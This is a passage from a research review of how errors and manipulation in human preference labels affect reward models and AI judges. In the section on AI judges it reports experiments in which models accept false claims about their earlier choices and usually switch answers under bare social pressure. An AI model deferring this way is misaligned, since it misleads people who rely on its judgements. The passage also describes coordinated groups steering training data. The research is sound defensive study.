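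### Reporting a norm instead of a taste

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite this research as showing that annotators sometimes override their own judgement to teach a model norms they want it to follow. Whether that is dishonest depends on what the developer asked. For example, an annotator may enjoy a cruel joke but think a chatbot shouldn't tell it to millions of strangers. Marking the joke down is honest if the developer asked which response the chatbot should give, but dishonest if the developer asked which response the annotator enjoyed more.

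Many forms ask only which response is "better", which an annotator can reasonably read as a question about personal taste or about how chatbots should behave. An annotator who gives either answer isn't lying, but the dataset then mixes the two. Under Coyne's authority account, the developer needs opinions about how chatbots should behave, whereas a company that wants to predict what users will enjoy needs personal tastes. A form could ask for both separately, as DIVE did with harm to oneself and harm to others.

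The annotator who wants a strictness of 6 but reports 10 is misreporting, even if they sincerely believe that accurate poems are better for everyone. Someone who personally dislikes strictness can truthfully report 6 if they think chatbots should be at 6. Selfish and public-spirited exaggeration have the same effect on the average, and developers can use the same defences against both.

### Organised manipulation

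The best-known case of people deliberately corrupting a chatbot together is Microsoft's Tay, which learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Treiman and colleagues recount how users trained it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic, and its account went offline within 16 hours. Anyone could teach Tay by talking to it, whereas hired annotators compare responses through accounts that a company can check and close.

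There is less evidence from preference collection itself. Only one contractor told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst responses, with no reported plan to steer the model in a particular direction. Research on strategic annotators relies mainly on hypothetical cases and examples from neighbouring fields. Hao and Duan cite weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain and MTurk workers who lie about their backgrounds to get better-paid tasks. These examples show that people misreport for their own benefit, but not how often groups try to steer preference data. A careful group would also be hard to detect, because its members could pass every golden question and give consistent answers on retests.

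On contested questions, even a small group could change which response wins the majority. If 60% of honest annotators favour one response, a group that always votes for the other can reverse the majority once it makes up more than a sixth of the pool. If 88% of honest annotators agree, the group would need to make up more than 43% of the pool.

The median offers some protection even against groups. In the five-person example, the annotators who want 5 and 6 can both report 10, and the median stays at 4. But if two newcomers who honestly want 10 join the pool, the median rises to 5. Strategyproof methods remove the reward for lying, but they don't control who the annotators are. A group that wants to steer a model could therefore have its members answer honestly and get more of them hired, or buy the verified accounts that AlgorithmWatch found on sale. To guard against this, a developer has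 to check who its annotators are and limit how many reports any one source can supply.

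## Checking preference labels through the models trained on them

Some bad reports pass both golden questions and retests, so a developer may also look for them by training a reward model on the dataset and examining what it has learned.

### Accuracy on unseen comparisons and unseen annotators

Developers routinely hold back some comparisons during training and count how often the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score. The result depends on the test labels as well as on the model. If the model picks the better response with probability $a$, and a share $e$ of the test labels are wrong at random, the measured accuracy is

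$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 20% of test labels are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time agrees with 74% of the labels, and one that is right 80% of the time agrees with 68%. Low agreement can therefore come from a poor model or from poor labels. High agreement rules out purely random labels, but the model may have learned a mistake the annotators share. If annotators always chose the longer response, a model that ranked responses only by length would agree with every label.

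In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI tested whether InstructGPT's reward model could predict the choices of annotators who hadn't supplied its training data. The team divided its annotators into five groups, trained a model on data from four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators who had supplied training data and 69.6% of the choices of those who hadn't. Two annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models matched a new annotator's choices almost as often as another annotator would have.

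This is good evidence that the models hadn't just learned a few people's quirks. But everyone in the five groups had passed the same screening and read the same manual, so a misreading they all shared would not have lowered the score. OpenAI also hired a separate group from the same vendors without the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training annotators did. This check was easier to pass, because GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions and most people would probably have preferred almost any model that had.

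### Swapping labels on purpose

A researcher can find out how much bad data these accuracy checks would miss by deliberately corrupting the labels. Wu, whose choice-blindness experiment showed that people often defend choices they didn't make, did this with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs, then trained two kinds of reward model, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

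The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy hardly moved at low swap rates. The Bradley–Terry model explains why. If a share $f$ of labels is swapped at random, a response that wins with probability $p$ appears to win with probability

$$p' = (1-f)p + f(1-p)$$

If the true score gap is 2, swapping 16.3% of labels reduces the better response's win rate from 88% to 76%, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.1. The better response still scores higher, as it does with annotators who toss coins, and accuracy depends only on which response scores higher.

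| Labels swapped | Apparent win rate, true gap of 2 | Fitted gap | Fall in the smaller model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 2.0 | – |
| 10% | 80% | 1.4 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 73% | 1.0 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 65% | 0.6 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

The formula explains the pattern better than it explains the exact figures. It predicts that a gap of 4 halves at about 10% swapped labels, a gap of 2 at about 20%, and a very small gap at 25%. The larger model's gap took more than 25% swapped labels to halve. Wu's halving points also come from a curve fitted to only five swap rates.

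Swapped labels make each comparison less informative. For closely matched responses, a dataset with 16.3% of its labels swapped needs about 2.2 times as many comparisons as one with no swapped labels to identify the better response with the same certainty, and a dataset with 30% swapped needs about six times as many. The smaller gap between scores isn't harmful in itself, since a developer could widen it by multiplying every score by two.

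Accuracy also doesn't show changes that cancel out. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model chose differently from the clean model on 11.3% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5.2% from wrong to right. Two clean models trained from different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs, so the swaps may not explain all of these changes.

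Models trained on partly swapped labels also relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped. With 50% swapped, the labels contained no information, but the model still tended to rank longer responses higher.

### Errors on close comparisons

Careless clicks can affect any pair, but weak preferences and misreadings mostly affect pairs that are hard to judge. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) similarly reports that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement in real datasets. Wu therefore compared two ways of swapping 30% of the labels. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest score gaps left most of the signal intact, but swapping them on the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. In the second case, the smaller model reversed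 40% of the clean model's rankings, compared with 20% when the same number of labels were swapped at random.

Part of the explanation is that random errors leave correct labels in the majority on every kind of pair. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one of two similar poems. If 30% of all labels are swapped at random, that poem still wins 54% of the time. If all the swaps fall on close pairs like this one, the poem wins only 40% of the time and the reward model learns the wrong order. Close pairs also have more influence on the scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information one comparison gives about a score gap is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the higher-scored item wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.10 for a gap of 2.

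This doesn't fully explain why so little of the signal survived, because the other 70% of labels were correct and included all the clearest cases. Wu suggests that most of the learning comes from close pairs, which is plausible but untested. The experiment also corrupted the labels more than ordinary indecision would. Annotators who guess at random on every close pair get about half of them right, which makes those labels uninformative rather than reversed. Annotators would reverse nearly all of them only if they shared a bias, such as a preference for confident answers.

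### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Wu then tested whether the damaged reward models choose worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest from sets of one to 64. A reward model trained on the unswapped labels graded the picks. With no labels swapped, selection raised the grade by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and at 50% the reward model chose no better than chance.

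Yet every reward model, including the one trained on noise, gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. This is bound to happen, because the highest of 64 random numbers from a bell curve averages 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A developer who watched only the reward model's scores would see them rise steadily even if the answers weren't getting better.

The grader was trained on the same labels as the clean model it graded, so 0.335 probably overstates what people would notice. Selection also has a weaker effect than reinforcement learning, which can push the language model towards whatever the reward model overrates. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that this later training amplifies the reward model's errors.

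### Tests that detect bad labels

Statistical tests can find damage that accuracy misses, but they need a baseline. One of Wu's tests, McNemar's test, compares two models using only the pairs that one gets right and the other gets wrong. With 10% of labels swapped, the clean model was right on about 520 of these pairs and the damaged one on about 445. A difference of 75 is near the limit of what chance could produce, and the test detected the damage in 64% of Wu's pairings of a clean model with a damaged one. With 20% or more of labels swapped, it detected the damage every time. A second test, which used five training runs, reliably detected the damage even at 10%.

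| Check | What it needs | Smallest swap rate that Wu detected reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | A clean model's accuracy for comparison | None set; a 10% swap costs 0.9 points |
| McNemar's test | One clean and one suspect model | 20% |
| Test across training runs | Five training runs and a clean reference | 10% |

In practice, a developer who suspects the labels has no model trained on clean labels to compare against. Relabelling a sample is a more direct check. If careful annotators relabel 400 pairs and disagree with the original label on 20%, the true disagreement rate is probably between 16% and 24%. This would cost about $520 at the $1.30 per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues estimated.

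The second labels can be wrong too, so a disagreement doesn't show that the original label was an error. If both sets are equally unreliable and their errors are independent, 20% disagreement means that about 11% of each set is wrong. Several new judgements per pair would give a better standard. The sample should include extra close pairs, where errors do more damage, and some pairs on which the reward model's prediction matches the label. A check limited to pairs where they differ would miss any labelling mistake the model has learned.

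### Agreement with AI judges

An AI judge can relabel the whole dataset cheaply, but how much it agrees with people depends on the question. In *DSArena* (2026), users submitted their own data-analysis tasks and chose between two anonymous reports. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compared conversations by AI caregivers, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked whether a response was an example of a specific violation.

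| Study | Question | AI agreement with people | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DSArena* | Which report is better? | 66–67% with one user's vote | None |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Which is better, or a tie? | 81.3% with the majority of three people (kappa 0.64) | Not directly comparable |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Is this a case of the named violation? | 86.7% with one person (kappa 0.71) | 88.9% between two people (kappa 0.76) |

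The judges did best on the narrow yes-or-no question, where they agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. On the open question in *DSArena*, three judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, disagreed with users about a third of the time. Users chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, compared with 57% for the judges. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report 68% to 78% of the time, while users chose it 41% of the time.

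The judges themselves had decided which reports were more correct, so their verdicts don't establish that the users' labels were wrong. Users may also have reasonably preferred a report they could read quickly. Replacing the users with AI judges would have changed the ranking of the chatbots as well as individual labels. The correlation between each judge's ranking and the users' ranking was only 0.46 to 0.64.

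Comparing an AI judge with the majority or average of several people makes the judge look better than it is. Suppose three people and an AI judge are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Any two of the people agree with each other 68% of the time, but the judge agrees with the majority of the three 74% of the time. The judge appears to outperform people only because the majority is more accurate than any one person.

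He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, corrected for this by also comparing each person with the median of the others. In one of their datasets, six people rated how well notes attached to code changes explained the reason for the change. GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, above the 0.69 among the six people. But each person's agreement with the median of the other five was 0.78. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored between 0.60 and 0.64.

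Across three kinds of software task, all three newer models fell significantly below this human standard in every overall comparison. Alpha also drops when a judge ranks the notes correctly but gives consistently lower scores, so the models might do better if they only had to choose between two responses.

Model judges can also seem better than humans on the items that divide people most. On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median rating was 0.41 to 0.45, while the human raters' agreement with each other was close to zero. He and colleagues put one of the human raters in the judge's place, selected summaries on which the other two disagreed, and found a similar lead for the human. Selecting items on which two people disagree guarantees low agreement between them, so almost any other rater looks good by comparison.

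Even a fair comparison shows only that a judge predicts what people reported. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that matching these reports means nothing if they are non-attitudes, and a judge may share people's sensitivity to wording. Agreement can therefore support using a judge to produce more labels of the same kind, but it doesn't validate the original labels.

A judge is more useful for deciding which labels to check. If an annotator and a judge are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, they agree on 68% of pairs, and those labels are right 94% of the time. On the other 32%, each is equally likely to be right, so a second annotator's time is best spent there. The benefit shrinks if both make the same mistakes, for instance by favouring long responses.

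### AI judges told they chose the other answer

Wu also tested whether AI judges would accept a false account of their own choices. Fifteen models each compared up to 200 pairs of responses and explained their choices. In one condition, the next message calmly thanked the model for preferring the response it had rejected and asked it to say more. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. The models did much better than the people in Wu's experiment, but their written explanations were still in the conversation.

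When the first answer contained only the choice, without reasons, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false statement, perhaps because they reread the two responses.

Social pressure had a stronger effect. In another condition, the message correctly identified the model's choice but said, without giving an argument, that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models that Wu tested correctly, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time.

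Most of these models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The weakness matters little when a judge labels each pair in a single step, because nobody replies to it. It could matter in systems where several AI judges discuss a case before settling on a score, such as CodeVisionary, which He and colleagues tested. If judges give way whenever another disagrees, their final agreement is weak evidence of the label's quality. A developer can avoid this by recording each judge's first answer before the discussion.

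### Whether better labels make better models

*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how relabelling affects safety classifiers, which are models that sort users' requests into safe and harmful. The researchers selected requests that were hard for an earlier classifier to classify, and six students relabelled 1,275 of them. The new labels differed from the originals for 27.5% of the requests. The researchers then trained the same model in the same way on each set of labels and measured F1, which combines the share of harmful requests that a classifier flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

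| Training labels | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.800 |
| New human labels | 0.811 |
| New human labels and a sentence on what the user wanted | 0.822 |

Relabelling changed more than a quarter of the labels but improved the result by only 1.1 points. The researchers' 95% interval for another of their models was about 1.2 points either side of its score. The students agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.55), so the new labels also contained considerable disagreement. Asking the students to describe the user's goal improved the result by as much again, which suggests that a little more information about each request can help as much as a corrected label.

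Large amounts of label noise clearly make reward models less accurate. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the training labels with random ones reduced a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%. Accuracy fell least on safety comparisons, probably because more of them have an obvious answer. With entirely random labels, overall accuracy was 53.2%, close to chance.

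The evidence on removing or down-weighting unreliable annotators is weaker. Ghafouri and colleagues left open whether filtering by consistency improves reward models, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* filtered only its test comparisons.

The closest later test is *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026). Its method alternates between estimating how often each annotator reports the likely answer and revising the likely answers, with more weight given to annotators who report them more often. It drops pairs whose likeliest answer is a tie and gives the rest more weight when reliable annotators agree. In the version with the simplest scaling, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one gets 0.5.

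The chatbots were trained on the MultiPref dataset by direct preference optimization, which doesn't use a separate reward model. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat an older GPT-4 model on two benchmarks graded by AI.

| Training data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotators count equally | 43.7% | 39.5% | 35.6% |
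| Least confident reports removed | 45.2% | 38.7% | 36.1% |
| Weighted by estimated reliability | 46.6% | 40.7% | 38.3% |

Across two base models, two datasets and three training methods, weighting raised the Arena-Hard score in ten of twelve cases, but the gain was statistically significant in only four. Some of the largest gains came where training without weighting had sharply lowered the score. On HelpSteer2, for example, one method reduced Llama's score from 36.9% to 6.1% without weighting and to 26.1% with it. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list as a substitute for the annotator's identity.

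They also measure an annotator's reliability by agreement with other annotators, not by consistency on repeated items, so the method may improve a chatbot's average performance by giving annotators in the minority less influence. The AI graders' scores wouldn't necessarily reflect that loss.

No published study appears to show that filtering annotators by their consistency on repeated items improves a reward model. A direct test would remove the least consistent annotators' reports from one copy of the training set and an equal number of randomly chosen reports from another, then compare the two reward models on the same test labels. Filtering the test labels as well could make the filter look useful when it isn't. If a reward model is right 80% of the time, reducing the error rate of the test labels from 20% to 10% raises its measured accuracy from 68% to 74%, although the model hasn't changed.
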